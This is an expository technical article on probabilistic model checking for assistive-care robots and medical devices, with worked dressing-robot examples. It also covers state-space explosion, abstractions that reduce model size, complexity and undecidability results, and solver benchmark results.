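# Probabilistic Model Checking of Assistive-Care Robots and Devices: How Far It Scales and Which Abstractions Make It Tractable

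## What probabilistic model checking does, and the care systems it is applied to

Probabilistic model checking is a method for calculating how likely a system is to meet a stated requirement. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system, in which some events have probabilities, and writes the requirement in a formal language. A program then computes the probability that the model meets the requirement, or checks whether that probability meets a threshold. The method grew out of ordinary model checking, which searches every state a design can reach for one that breaks a rule. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the first algorithms to the 1980s, when they were developed to prove randomised computer programs correct. Engineers have since applied the method to communication protocols, airbags, satellites and living cells.

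Model checking is attractive for safety work because it takes account of every course of events that the model allows, including rare ones. A hundred trials of a robot, by contrast, will probably miss a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts.

Researchers have modelled very different kinds of care system in this way. A dressing robot is an arm that helps someone into a garment, and Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, model what happens when the garment snags. Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks*, simulate a mobile robot that patrols a home of 30 marked locations to check on a frail resident. A sensor-equipped home may have no robot. Kunnappilly, Marinescu and Seceleanu (2019), in *A Model-Checking-Based Framework for Analyzing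 Ambient Assisted Living Solutions*, analyse designs in which pulse, fall and fire sensors feed a decision program that alerts a caregiver or the fire brigade. Chen, Diciolla and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative Verification of Implantable Cardiac Pacemakers*, join a model of a pacemaker to a model of the heart and check that the pacemaker corrects slow heartbeats without causing fast ones. With insulin pumps, the uncertain part is often the patient. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a study in which researchers extracted pump users' habits from clinical data and checked how each pattern of behaviour affected blood glucose.

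### Markov chains, choices and requirements

The simplest model is a Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, each describing everything the model represents about the situation, and each state has a list of possible next states with probabilities that add up to 1. The next step depends only on the current state. If a robot is to give up after its third snag, the state therefore has to include the number of snags so far. Recording history in this way is one reason why the state space (the set of all states that a model can be in) grows so fast.

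A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds decisions to a Markov chain. Each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own list of next states and probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) teaches the idea with Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The die roll is random, but when it lands on the basket, the player may pick any fruit, and the rules assign no probability to that choice. Such an open choice is called nondeterminism.

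A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Once someone fixes a policy, the MDP turns back into a Markov chain and every event has a probability again. In one position of a small version of Orchard, picking one kind of fruit gives the players a 19/24 chance of winning and picking the other gives them 20/27, so the best policy picks the first kind.

In care models, the open choice sometimes belongs to the machine, and the checker looks for the policy that performs best. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016) assigns probabilities to people and surroundings but leaves the system's own decisions open for the checker to pick. Sometimes the choice instead belongs to a person or process whose behaviour can't be given probabilities, and the useful answer is the worst case. That worst case can be unrealistic. Chen and colleagues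 object to an earlier pacemaker study whose heart model could send a signal at any moment within an interval. It allowed rhythms far more irregular than a realistic heart produces, which hinders checking some properties of the device. Chen and colleagues instead use a heart model that switches between normal and abnormal beats with set probabilities.

Requirements need a language too. The usual one is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. A typical requirement looks like this:

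$$P_{\ge 0.9}\,[\,F\ \textit{done}\,]$$

This means that, with probability at least 0.9, the system eventually reaches a state labelled "done". $F$ stands for "eventually", $G$ for "always", and $F_{\le 30}$ for "within 30 steps". Writing $P_{=?}$ in place of the bound makes the tool compute the probability. An MDP has two such probabilities, $P_{\max=?}$ and $P_{\min=?}$, which are the highest and lowest that any policy can produce. A bound like "at least 0.9" normally has to hold under every policy. Tools can also compute expected amounts, such as the average number of attempts before a task ends.

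Expressions can sit inside one another. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, start from a plain-English requirement that a dressing robot notice possible collisions with the wearer "with a high level of accuracy". With a NASA tool that turns structured English into logic, they arrive at

$$P_{\ge 1}\,[\,G\,(\textit{collision possible} \Rightarrow P_{\ge 0.9}[\textit{collision detected}])\,]$$

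This demands that, with probability 1, whenever a collision is possible the chance of detecting it is at least 0.9. (Strictly, the tool's output is in PCTL*, a somewhat richer relative of PCTL.)

### Building, solving and reading a model

Volk and colleagues divide the work into three steps, the first of which is building the model. For a large model, the engineer writes a program in a modelling language instead of listing the states by hand. The program defines variables and the rules by which they change, and the tool applies those rules from the initial state until it finds no new states. The model of the full Orchard game has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions.

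Then come the equations. To find the best probability of reaching a goal, the tool gives every state $s$ an unknown $x_s$. It sets $x_s = 1$ in goal states and $x_s = 0$ in states from which the goal is out of reach. For all the others,

$$x_s = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{s'}$$

where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. A state is worth the average of what may follow it, under the best available action. For the worst case a minimum replaces the maximum. In a Markov chain there is only one action per state, so the maximum disappears and ordinary linear equations remain.

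For large models, a common approach is to start from a guess and apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing, so the answer comes with a tolerance. This tolerance can affect the result considerably. At Storm's default precision of one in a million, Volk and colleagues get 0.6314 for the best chance of winning Orchard, but with the precision loosened to 0.1, they get 0.5815.

Besides the number, a tool can return the policy that achieves it. The engineer can then fix that policy and check other properties of the resulting Markov chain, which can show that a policy chosen for one objective does less well on another. The policy with the best overall chance of winning Orchard collects all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.773, whereas a policy built for cherries alone does so with probability 0.912. Similarly, a dressing policy tuned for finishing the job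 could do badly on the wearer's discomfort, and the engineer would need a separate query to find out.

Four tools come up repeatedly. Rafiq and colleagues, Hamilton and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all use PRISM, from the University of Oxford. Storm, which can read PRISM's modelling language, is open source, about a decade old, and has a reputation for speed and a large set of Python libraries. The Modest toolset is an integrated environment with its own modelling language. Uppaal exhaustively checks timed automata, which are models with clocks, but without probabilities. Its extension Uppaal SMC does statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from many simulated runs.

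### A dressing robot in five states

A small example with invented numbers shows the whole procedure. A robot tries to pull a sleeve onto someone's arm. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and snags with probability 0.2. The sensors detect a snag with probability 0.9, and if they miss it, the task aborts. After a detected snag, the robot tries to free the garment. With probability $r$ it succeeds and returns to dressing; otherwise the task aborts.

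| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| dressing | done (0.8), snag (0.2) |
| snag | recovery (0.9), aborted (0.1) |
| recovery | dressing ($r$), aborted ($1-r$) |
| done | done (1) |
| aborted | aborted (1) |

The question is $P_{=?}[F\ \textit{done}]$, starting from "dressing". The unknown is 1 for "done" and 0 for "aborted", which leaves three equations:

$$x_{\text{dressing}} = 0.8 + 0.2\,x_{\text{snag}}, \qquad x_{\text{snag}} = 0.9\,x_{\text{recovery}}, \qquad x_{\text{recovery}} = r\,x_{\text{dressing}}$$

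Substituting the last two into the first gives $x_{\text{dressing}} = 0.8 + 0.18\,r\,x_{\text{dressing}}$, and therefore

$$P(\textit{done}) = \frac{0.8}{1 - 0.18\,r}$$

The 0.18 is the probability that an attempt snags and the sensors detect it. Each pass through the loop multiplies the probability that the task is still in progress by $0.18r$, and the fraction adds up the probabilities of success after zero, one, two or any greater number of recoveries. The equation gives this sum exactly, whereas a hundred thousand simulated runs would only approximate it.

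At $r = 0.8$ the answer is $0.8/0.856$, or about 0.935. A tool that solves for it iteratively would start at 0 and then compute 0.8, 0.915, 0.932 and 0.934 as it approaches this value.

Leaving $r$ as a letter is useful in its own right. Model checking that returns a formula in the unknown probabilities goes by the name of parametric model checking, and the formula can answer design questions that a single number cannot. Suppose the requirement is $P_{\ge 0.9}[F\ \textit{done}]$. Then

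$$\frac{0.8}{1-0.18\,r} \ge 0.9 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r \ge \frac{0.1}{0.162} \approx 0.617$$

The robot meets the requirement only if at least about 62 per cent of its recoveries work. Even if every recovery worked ($r = 1$), the formula would give only 0.976, so meeting a requirement of 0.98 would take fewer snags or better detection of them. The hardest of the numbers to estimate is also $r$, since a hundred dressings would yield only about twenty recoveries.

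The chain becomes an MDP, still with five states, if there are two ways to respond to a detected snag. The robot can free the garment alone, which works with probability 0.8, or ask the wearer to help, which works with probability 0.5 (also an invented figure). If the robot's controller decides, the best policy is always to work alone, and the answer stays at 0.935. If the wearer decides, and nobody knows how often they will prefer to help, the checker reports the minimum, $0.8/0.91$, or 0.879. The requirement then fails, even though the probabilities in the model are the same in both cases.

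### Three meanings of "scales"

Whether probabilistic model checking scales to real care systems depends on computation, modelling effort, and validity for the person receiving care. Success on one of these is little evidence of success on the other two.

When computer scientists ask how far a method scales, they usually mean how many states a machine can store and solve. The five-state chain can be solved by hand. Even Orchard, a simple children's game, grows from 90 states with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each to over 22,000 in the full game. Kunnappilly and colleagues reached the limit with their sensor-equipped home. Uppaal could exhaustively check the small design, which had two sensors and a phone, but for the full design they had to use simulated runs, and PRISM could handle only a cut-down version. Time matters as well as memory, because a robot that replans while it moves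 cannot wait long for an answer. Hamilton and colleagues consider it "rather costly" to compute a full MDP policy for their home robot during operation, so they find candidate paths with a conventional route-finding algorithm and use PRISM only to evaluate them.

Modelling takes people's time, which a faster solver does not reduce. Chakraborty and colleagues report that two researchers took ten weeks to turn 146 requirements from a hazard analysis of a dressing robot into 117 distinct formal ones, with about ten hours of discussion with a dressing-robot expert to settle what the sentences meant. Only 10 of the 117 contain a probability. The 0.9 probability in the requirement on detecting collisions came from the expert's experience of laboratory dressing experiments, as did the decision that "timely" corrective action means within 30 seconds. These are reasonable ways to fill a gap, but a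 proof that the robot detects 90 per cent of collisions is only as useful as the reason for choosing 90. A check for contradictions then found two conflicts between requirements and many gaps in what the set assumes about the robot's starting condition. All this work was done before anyone had written a model to check the requirements against.

A care system may need more than one model. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) splits a dressing system into linked parts. Picking the garment off its peg has a 90-second limit, so it needs a continuous-time model. User monitoring is modelled as a Markov chain, in which the system chooses between a fast classifier of medium accuracy and a slower, more accurate one. The dressing itself depends on both the garment picking and the monitoring. Each part needs its own states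 and parameters, and the modeller has to connect the parts correctly.

Effort also grows with the number of people in care if each person has their own model. Contreras, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalised Formal Verification Framework for Monitoring Activities of Daily Living*, built such models for older adults living alone in Edinburgh. They interviewed each participant, installed 15 to 24 sensors in the home and collected between 7 and 21 days of data. A program generates the model from the home's layout and the sensor positions, which saves a good deal of labour, but the researchers still write each person's requirements by hand. Their models contain no probabilities; a probabilistic version would also require estimating how often each resident does each activity.

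A model is valid if its states and probabilities match the real person. The Edinburgh models have an advantage over most here because they use the resident's own recorded behaviour. The heart model that Chen and colleagues use can also be adapted to an individual, because its probabilities of switching between kinds of beat can come from the patient's data. Paoletti, Patanè and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Closed-loop quantitative verification of rate-adaptive pacemakers*, evaluated a pacemaker design on a pool of virtual patients and three subjects, a small sample for drawing conclusions about patients in general. Rafiq and colleagues acknowledge that their published dressing model, which has ten task stages, does not fully capture the continuous dynamics of the robot's low-level control.

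More computing cannot close that gap, because the guarantee applies only to the model. *Quest for correctness*, a set of lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, describes model-based verification as "only as good as the model of the system".

The five-state model gives the attempt after a snag the same 0.8 chance of success as the first attempt. This may be wrong, because a sleeve that has caught once may sit badly and the wearer may have tensed up. Suppose that every attempt after a recovery succeeds with probability 0.6. Representing this takes one extra state, "dressing again", which adds negligible computation but gives the engineer another probability to find. It also raises the recovery rate needed to meet the requirement from 0.617 to 0.694. A robot with a recovery rate of $r = 0.65$ therefore passes in the five-state model, at 0.906, and fails in the six-state one, at 0.892. Both calculations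 are correct, and choosing between the models requires observations of people putting on sleeves.

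## Theory: why models grow, and what each abstraction saves

Consider an invented robot that helps one person at home. Its model records the robot's position (30 places), the person's position (the same 30), the battery charge (10 levels), the person's fatigue (4 levels), eight yes/no facts such as whether the person has taken their medicine, and the minutes since the robot started (60 values). Eight yes/no facts have $2^8 = 256$ settings. Almost any value of one variable can occur together with any value of the others, so the sizes multiply:

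$$30 \times 30 \times 10 \times 4 \times 256 \times 60 = 552{,}960{,}000$$

This multiplication is called state-space explosion, and it happens here even in a model that most carers would find crude. The checker also has to store the transitions. At four per state and 12 bytes each (8 for the probability and 4 for the index of the next state), they take up about 26.5 GB before the checker calculates anything. Adding a ninth yes/no fact doubles the number of states. Adding a second resident, with their own position and fatigue level, multiplies it by 120, to more than 66 billion.

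The product is an upper limit, because some combinations never occur. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. On a 3 × 3 grid the taxi's variables allow 108 combinations, but the model has only 93 states, partly because a taxi at the charging station always has a full battery. The number of states still grows faster than the grid, presumably because a larger grid also needs more battery levels. A 100 × 100 grid has a hundred times as many squares as a 10 × 10 grid but over a thousand times as many states (about ten million, compared with about 8,200).

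Finer maps have the same effect. In PRISM's *Grid World Robot*, a robot crosses an $n \times n$ grid while a janitor wanders around. The robot keeps to two edges, so it has about $2n$ possible positions, while the janitor has $n^2$. Doubling $n$ therefore multiplies the number of states by about eight, from 15,840 at $n = 16$ to 128,960 at $n = 32$. At $n = 128$ there are 8.3 million. If the robot could go anywhere on the grid, each doubling would multiply the number of states by about 16.

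### How hard the calculation is

Given the list of states, the calculation is fairly easy in theory. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, describe how to write an MDP as a linear program, which is a search for the smallest (or largest) numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. For the best probability of reaching a goal, the program looks for the smallest $x_s$ with $x_s = 1$ in goal states and, everywhere else,

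$$x_s \ge \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x_{s'} \quad \text{for every action } a$$

In the dressing example, the robot's two ways of dealing with a snag give $x_{\text{recovery}} \ge 0.8\,x_{\text{dressing}}$ and $x_{\text{recovery}} \ge 0.5\,x_{\text{dressing}}$, and the smallest value that satisfies both is $0.8\,x_{\text{dressing}}$. Solving the program therefore finds the best action without trying each policy in turn. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of that size.

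Size here means the number of states and transitions, not the length of the engineer's description. Thirty yes/no variables fit on a page but have over a billion possible combinations of values. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is therefore still exponential in the number of components.

By default, most tools use value iteration, the repeated updating described earlier, rather than linear programming. They sometimes use policy iteration, which starts from any policy, computes its value, improves it where it can and repeats. Both methods take exponential time in the worst case. Hartmanns and colleagues built a small model on which value iteration can give a wrong answer. It has two rows of $n$ states, with a shortcut to the end of a row, and each step along a row has an even chance of sending the system back to the start. With $n = 20$ the model has 41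 states and the best probability of success is 2/3, but basic value iteration in two tools returned 0.5. The effect of the values at the far end of a row halves with each step back towards the start, and the tools stopped updating before it had noticeably changed the result. Sound variants of value iteration and exact arithmetic avoid the error but take longer. A care task in which any mishap sends the robot back to the beginning has a similar structure, so basic value iteration may give a wrong answer even when the model of the task is small.

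Deadlines can also make planning harder. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) settled how hard it is to find the best first action when the process stops after $H$ steps, a question open since 1987. If $H$ is about as large as the model, the problem is polynomial. If $H$ can be any number written in binary, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time and that no polynomial algorithm for it exists. A short binary number can describe a long process because each extra digit doubles the number of steps. The effect is like having $H$ copies of the model, one for each step. The best action can also change as time runs out. For example, a robot might recharge first if it has 40 minutes left but not if it has only five.

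This theorem matters little for a one-hour care task, since 60 is a small number. The stacked copies still enlarge the model, and they account for the factor of 60 in the home robot model.

### Hidden intentions and continuous motion

All of this assumes that the decision-maker can observe the whole state. A robot can detect that someone is standing in the kitchen, but not whether they want tea or their medication. An MDP whose state is partly hidden is called a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and its policies can use only what the robot has observed.

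The robot's best summary of its observations is a belief, which gives a probability for each hidden state. Suppose the robot starts out believing that a person is equally likely to want tea or tablets, and that people who want tea glance at the kettle twice as often as people who want tablets. One glance raises the probability of tea to 2/3, a second to 4/5, a third to 8/9, and each further glance produces a new belief. Even with only two possible intentions, the robot can therefore reach infinitely many beliefs, and it may have to choose an action in any of them.

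Because of this, no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some plan reaches the goal with at least a given probability. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this undecidability result, which *A Note on Quantum Markov Models* (2019) restates. According to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013), the problem remains undecidable when the robot is restricted to policies with finite memory. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) adds that no algorithm can even approximate the best probability in general. These results do not rule out approximating the lowest probability, which is the relevant one when the state being reached is harmful.

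Some narrower questions have algorithms. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) proves that deciding whether the robot can reach its goal with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) covers whether policies with little memory can bring that probability arbitrarily close to 1. NP-complete problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm, but they are still far easier than undecidable ones. Neither result settles whether the robot can meet a threshold such as 0.95, which a care requirement is more likely to demand than 1.

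A deadline helps more, because only finitely many sequences of observations fit into a limited time. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied a case close to care robotics, in which the assistant sees everything except the person's goal, which stays fixed during the task. They proved that choosing the best help over a short horizon is PSPACE-complete, even when every action's outcome is certain. Such problems can be solved with polynomial memory, but all known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case.

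Their proof uses a person whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" and then study an easier class, in which the person is competent, accepts any help that suits their goal, and loses nothing when the help is useless. In this class, a simple assistant that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. Its expected loss is at most the entropy of the goals, a measure of the initial uncertainty. With eight equally likely goals the entropy is three bits, so the assistant misses at most three opportunities to help, on average. This result is strong for the desktop software on which they tested related methods, but much less reassuring for a robot that holds someone's arm, because unwanted physical help can hurt.

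An engineer can avoid the POMDP by assuming that the robot can observe the person's intention. The best probability in the resulting MDP is at least as high as any the robot can achieve, because the MDP's policy can fetch the tablets before the person has given any sign of wanting them. The engineer can therefore use this probability to rule out a design, but not to establish that one is good enough.

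Continuous quantities make the state space infinite even when no state is hidden. An elbow can bend to any angle, and a task can take any length of time. Hybrid automata keep such quantities continuous, but for an ordinary MDP the engineer has to divide them into steps. A hundred steps for each of an arm's six joints gives $10^{12}$ arm positions. Volk and colleagues warn that a counter with no upper limit also makes the state space infinite. If the dressing robot counts its snags, someone has to cap the count, or the tool will keep finding new states forever.

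### When a smaller model gives the same answer

Merging two states is harmless if they are bisimilar, meaning that nothing the system does from then on could tell them apart. Formally, states $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar if both are goal states or neither is, and for every action $a$ in $s$ there is an action $b$ in $t$ (and vice versa) such that

$$\sum_{s' \in C} P(s,a,s') = \sum_{s' \in C} P(t,b,s') \quad \text{for every group } C \text{ of bisimilar states}$$

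*Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) states that merging bisimilar states in a Markov chain preserves the probability of satisfying any requirement in linear temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of events over time. But bisimilarity requires probabilities to match exactly. If a robot succeeds at one errand with probability 0.90 and at another with 0.91, the corresponding states are not bisimilar. Measured probabilities will almost never match exactly.

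Schmidt and colleagues prove that if an engineer merges states that aren't bisimilar and averages their transition probabilities, the result is neither a guaranteed upper bound nor a guaranteed lower bound on the true probability. For example, a handover might fail with probability 0.02 when the person is rested and 0.2 when they are tired. A model that merges the two states would use the average, 0.11, which is much too low if the robot only hands things over in the evening, when the person is tired. In Schmidt and colleagues' counterexample, the true best probability is 0.6. Merging two states gives 0.5, and merging a third state with them gives 1.

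They compare averaging with two cautious methods. An interval model keeps the whole range, here 0.02 to 0.2, and the checker computes the best and worst results that the range allows. The true value always lies between these bounds, but they can be far apart. Over ten handovers, the probability of at least one failure is between 0.18 and 0.89. The other method is a stochastic game, an MDP with two players, in which an opponent picks which of the merged states the system is really in. This usually gives tighter bounds, because the opponent has to take all of a state's probabilities together and can't mix the worst from several states. In their experiments the two bounds were often equal. Averaging often worked well too, but it sometimes produced a very bad policy without any warning.

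An abstraction can therefore be exact, err on the safe side, or have an error of unknown size. Which applies depends on the system as much as on the technique.

### The modeller's abstractions

Tools can look for bisimilar states automatically, but the full model may be too large to build in the first place. Most of the reduction happens earlier, when an engineer decides what to include in the model. The table applies each common decision separately to the home robot. Two rows start from a larger model because the original model, with 553 million states, already uses a map of places and treats dressing as a single step.

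| Decision | States before | States after | A question it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the fatigue level | 553 million | 138 million | Does the robot ask for help when the person is exhausted? |
| Count the eight facts | 553 million | 19 million | Has the person taken their medicine? |
| Use 30 places instead of a grid of 10,000 squares | 61 trillion | 553 million | How close does the robot pass to the person? |
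| Use five-minute steps | 553 million | 111 million | Does help arrive within three minutes? |
| Replace ten dressing stages by their outcome | 5.5 billion | 553 million | How often does the sleeve snag? |
| Leave the person's response open instead of modelling fatigue | 553 million | 138 million | How likely is success with a typical person? |
| Make two models with four facts each | 553 million | 69 million in total | Does a slow dressing delay the medicine? |

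**Dropping a variable** is exact if neither the requirement nor the behaviour of anything else in the model depends on it. Volk and colleagues leave the basket and the number of players out of their model of the Orchard game. The players win or lose together, and the fruit on the trees determines whether they have won, so neither omission changes the result. Dropping fatigue is not exact, because a tired person responds differently. Without it, the engineer has to describe the person's response with either an average, whose error is unknown, or a cautious range.

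Unneeded variables may be rarer than one would hope. Schmidt and colleagues searched for them automatically and couldn't remove any in 38 per cent of their benchmarks, because every variable mattered to the requirement in at least some states. They had more success merging values. For instance, a taxi's exact battery level may matter only when it is far from the charger. One version of the method kept fewer than 20 per cent of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks, but it had to solve the full model first to find out what to merge, so it can't be used directly on a model that is too large to solve. Applying rules from a small version of a model to a larger one still saved space, but the resulting policy was sometimes the worst possible.

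**Counting instead of naming** can save far more. The Orchard model records how many pieces of fruit hang on each tree and ignores which ones. Four trees with four pieces each then have $5^4 = 625$ settings instead of $2^{16} = 65{,}536$. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Symmetry Reduction for Probabilistic Model Checking*, give the general formula. If $N$ interchangeable components have $M$ states each, counting reduces

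$$M^N \quad \text{to} \quad \binom{M+N-1}{N}$$

For eight yes/no facts, this reduces 256 states to 9. If each of the eight had four stages, it would reduce 65,536 states to 165.

The formula is exact only if swapping any two components changes neither the system's behaviour nor the truth of the requirement. Eight identical, adjacent drawers might qualify, but medicine, tea and curtains don't, because the robot has to go to different rooms for them and they are not equally important. The engineer can instead track the medicine separately and count how many of the other seven facts are true, which gives $2 \times 8 = 16$ settings rather than 9. The engineer can then check requirements about the medicine again, but the answer is exact only if the other seven are interchangeable.

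**Replacing geometry by a map of places** is a common abstraction. A home of 10 by 10 metres has 10,000 squares of 10 centimetres, so two moving bodies have 100 million joint positions. A map of places has far fewer, but it doesn't distinguish two bodies touching in the kitchen from two bodies three metres apart there. It can also lose information about where a person came from. Someone who enters the corridor from the bedroom will usually carry on to the kitchen, but a Markov chain with a single "corridor" state may send them back half the time. Splitting the corridor by direction of travel fixes this with few extra states. In general, though, measuring the error of such a map requires comparing it with a finer model or with real movements.

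**Coarsening time** has better theory behind it. In *Performance Analysis of Probabilistic Timed Automata using Digital Clocks*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues study models that combine probabilities, open choices and continuous clocks. They prove that replacing the continuous clocks with whole-number ones leaves the probabilities of reaching a state, and the expected times and costs, exactly the same. This holds if every timing condition compares one clock with a whole number using "at least", "at most" or "exactly". A rule like "wait between 4 and 8 minutes" qualifies, but "wait less than 8 minutes" does not, nor does any comparison between two clocks. They also identify properties for which whole-number clocks fail.

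That theorem lets an engineer replace continuous time with one-minute steps, but it justifies five-minute steps only if all the limits are multiples of five. If dressing takes 7 to 8 minutes, rounding it to 5 or 10 produces a different system. Widening the range to 5 to 10 minutes and leaving the exact duration open is conservative, because the wider model still includes everything that could really happen.

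Dropping the clock altogether saves the full factor of 60. Together with counting the facts, it leaves the home robot with

$$30 \times 30 \times 10 \times 4 \times 9 = 324{,}000$$

states and about 16 MB of transitions, small enough for an old laptop. The price is that the engineer can no longer check deadlines. There is one partial way round this. If every step of the model lasts exactly one minute, the requirement $F_{\le 60}\ \textit{done}$ makes the checker repeat its calculation 60 times on the small model, and it needs to remember only the latest round. But crossing a room and putting on a cardigan don't take the same time, and a rule such as "give the tablets at minute 40" needs a clock inside the model. The expense is real: in experiments on an Ethernet protocol, PRISM had to use its compressed storage for all the whole-number-clock runs because the models with deadlines were so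 big.

**Replacing a subsystem by its outcome probabilities** means solving one part separately and putting only the result into the larger model. The five-state dressing chain finishes with probability 0.935, so the home model can treat dressing as one step with a 0.935 chance of success and a 0.065 chance of an abort. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026) formalises this kind of shortcut for Markov chains in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The paper covers the probability of reaching a state and expected totals, such as the average time a task takes. The shortcut can therefore preserve the average duration of dressing, but not the probability that it takes less than five minutes, which depends on the spread of durations.

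The shortcut is exact only if the result does not depend on anything outside the part. If the robot frees a snagged sleeve 50 per cent of the time for tired people, instead of 80 per cent, the success rate for dressing drops from 0.935 to 0.879, so the home model needs a separate figure for each fatigue level. Decisions inside the part can also cause problems, because the policy that gives dressing its best chance of success may use up the battery that the robot needs for its next errand.

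**Leaving a choice open** and taking the worst case, as with the wearer who may or may not help with a snag, gives a conservative result as long as the open choice includes everything the person might do. But an MDP resolves all open choices together, to maximize or minimize the same probability. If the robot's decisions and the person's are both open, $P_{\max}$ is computed as if the person always did whatever suits the robot, and $P_{\min}$ as if the robot worked against its own task. The engineer has to fix the robot's policy before looking for the worst case, or use a stochastic game with the person as the opponent.

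**Splitting the model** avoids multiplying the state counts of its parts. Three parts with 100 states each can have a million states when combined, but only 300 in total when analysed separately. The split is exact when the parts don't affect each other. It is also exact when the system passes from one part to the next and never returns, provided that the engineer solves the last part first and uses its values at each point where the earlier part hands over. Otherwise, adding the parts' failure probabilities gives a crude but reliable upper bound on the chance that any of them fails. If dressing and the medicine round each fail with probability at most 0.05, the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.10, however they are connected. If they were independent, the bound would be 0.0975, so allowing for dependence raises it only slightly when failures are rare. Each 0.05 must already account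 for the effect of the other task, which someone who models the tasks separately is likely to leave out.

### What the theorems leave open about care

Complexity results describe the worst model of a given type, so they are little help in predicting whether a particular care model will be difficult to analyse. Fern and colleagues' hard cases required an implausibly secretive person, whereas Hartmanns and colleagues needed only a 41-state model to make two good tools give wrong results. The number of states is also a poor guide. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' survey of applications includes Bluetooth models with more than $10^{10}$ states, which researchers could analyse because the models were very regular. A home, with its furniture and its occupants' habits, may be less regular than a communication protocol, but no theorem shows whether it is.

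An exact abstraction also preserves any mistakes in the larger model. Suppose an engineer has no data on tired people and gives all four fatigue levels the same probability of a snag. If the levels differ in no other way, they are bisimilar, and merging them changes no answers. The merged model still contains the untested assumption that fatigue does not affect how often sleeves snag.

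## Benchmark experiments: how large a model the tools can solve

Theory can't predict how hard a particular model will be to solve, so tool developers measure the difficulty on benchmarks, which are standard models with set questions and, in many cases, known answers. In March 2026, Hartmanns and colleagues published a comparison of the three main ways to solve an MDP: value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming. They used two independent tools, Storm and mcsta (the model checker in the Modest toolset), and gave each run four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes. They counted an answer as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1 per cent.

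The main set has 80 problems. Fifty come from a public collection of case studies, 18 involve movement on a grid, and 12 contain loops in which a policy can stay forever. A problem qualified only if at least one algorithm took more than 5 seconds on it and at least one finished within 2 minutes. The set is therefore good for ranking algorithms but not for finding the largest solvable model, because it excludes any model that no algorithm could solve within 2 minutes.

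| Method | Program | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic value iteration | Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Basic value iteration | mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Interval iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Value iteration, exact fractions | Storm | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| Policy iteration, exact fractions | Storm | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Linear programming | Storm with Gurobi | 47 | 1 | 32 |
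| Linear programming | Storm with GLPK | 7 | 0 | 73 |

This is nearly the reverse of what the complexity results suggest. Linear programming is the only one of the three methods guaranteed to run in polynomial time, yet Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, solved 47 problems, and the free solver GLPK solved seven. Giving Gurobi 16 processor threads instead of four raised its total only to about 55. Basic value iteration, which can take exponential time, returned an answer to all but one problem in each tool, but some of those answers were wrong.

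### Why value iteration stops too early

Value iteration stops when no estimate changes by more than the tolerance from one iteration to the next. Such small changes can mean either that the estimates are nearly right or that they are still far off and moving slowly.

Suppose that a fall sensor checks on someone once a second. Each second there is a one in two million chance that the person falls and the same chance that the sensor's battery dies, so each event happens about once in 23 days. The probability that the fall comes first is 0.5. Value iteration looks for it by repeating

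$$x \leftarrow 0.0000005 + 0.999999\,x$$

The first update raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0000005. With an absolute tolerance of one in a million, the tool stops there and reports a probability of practically zero. With a relative tolerance of the same size, it performs about 693,000 updates and stops at 0.25.

Interval iteration fixes this by computing a second series of estimates that starts at 1 and decreases. The true value always lies between the two series, so the tool can stop once the gap is small enough. In the fall example, the bounds after 693,000 updates are still 0.25 and 0.75. The tool needs about 13.8 million updates to narrow the gap to one in a million, but would need fewer than 4,000 if the model used hour-long steps. The five-state dressing model converges much faster because the robot soon leaves the loop of snags and recoveries. With a recovery rate of 0.8, four updates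 give bounds of 0.9342 and 0.9346.

The upper series can get stuck above the true value. If a robot is allowed to wait in the hall forever, waiting has the same value as being in the hall. An upper estimate of 1 for the hall therefore gives waiting an estimate of 1, which keeps the hall's estimate at 1. Tools prevent this by finding such loops beforehand and merging each into a single state.

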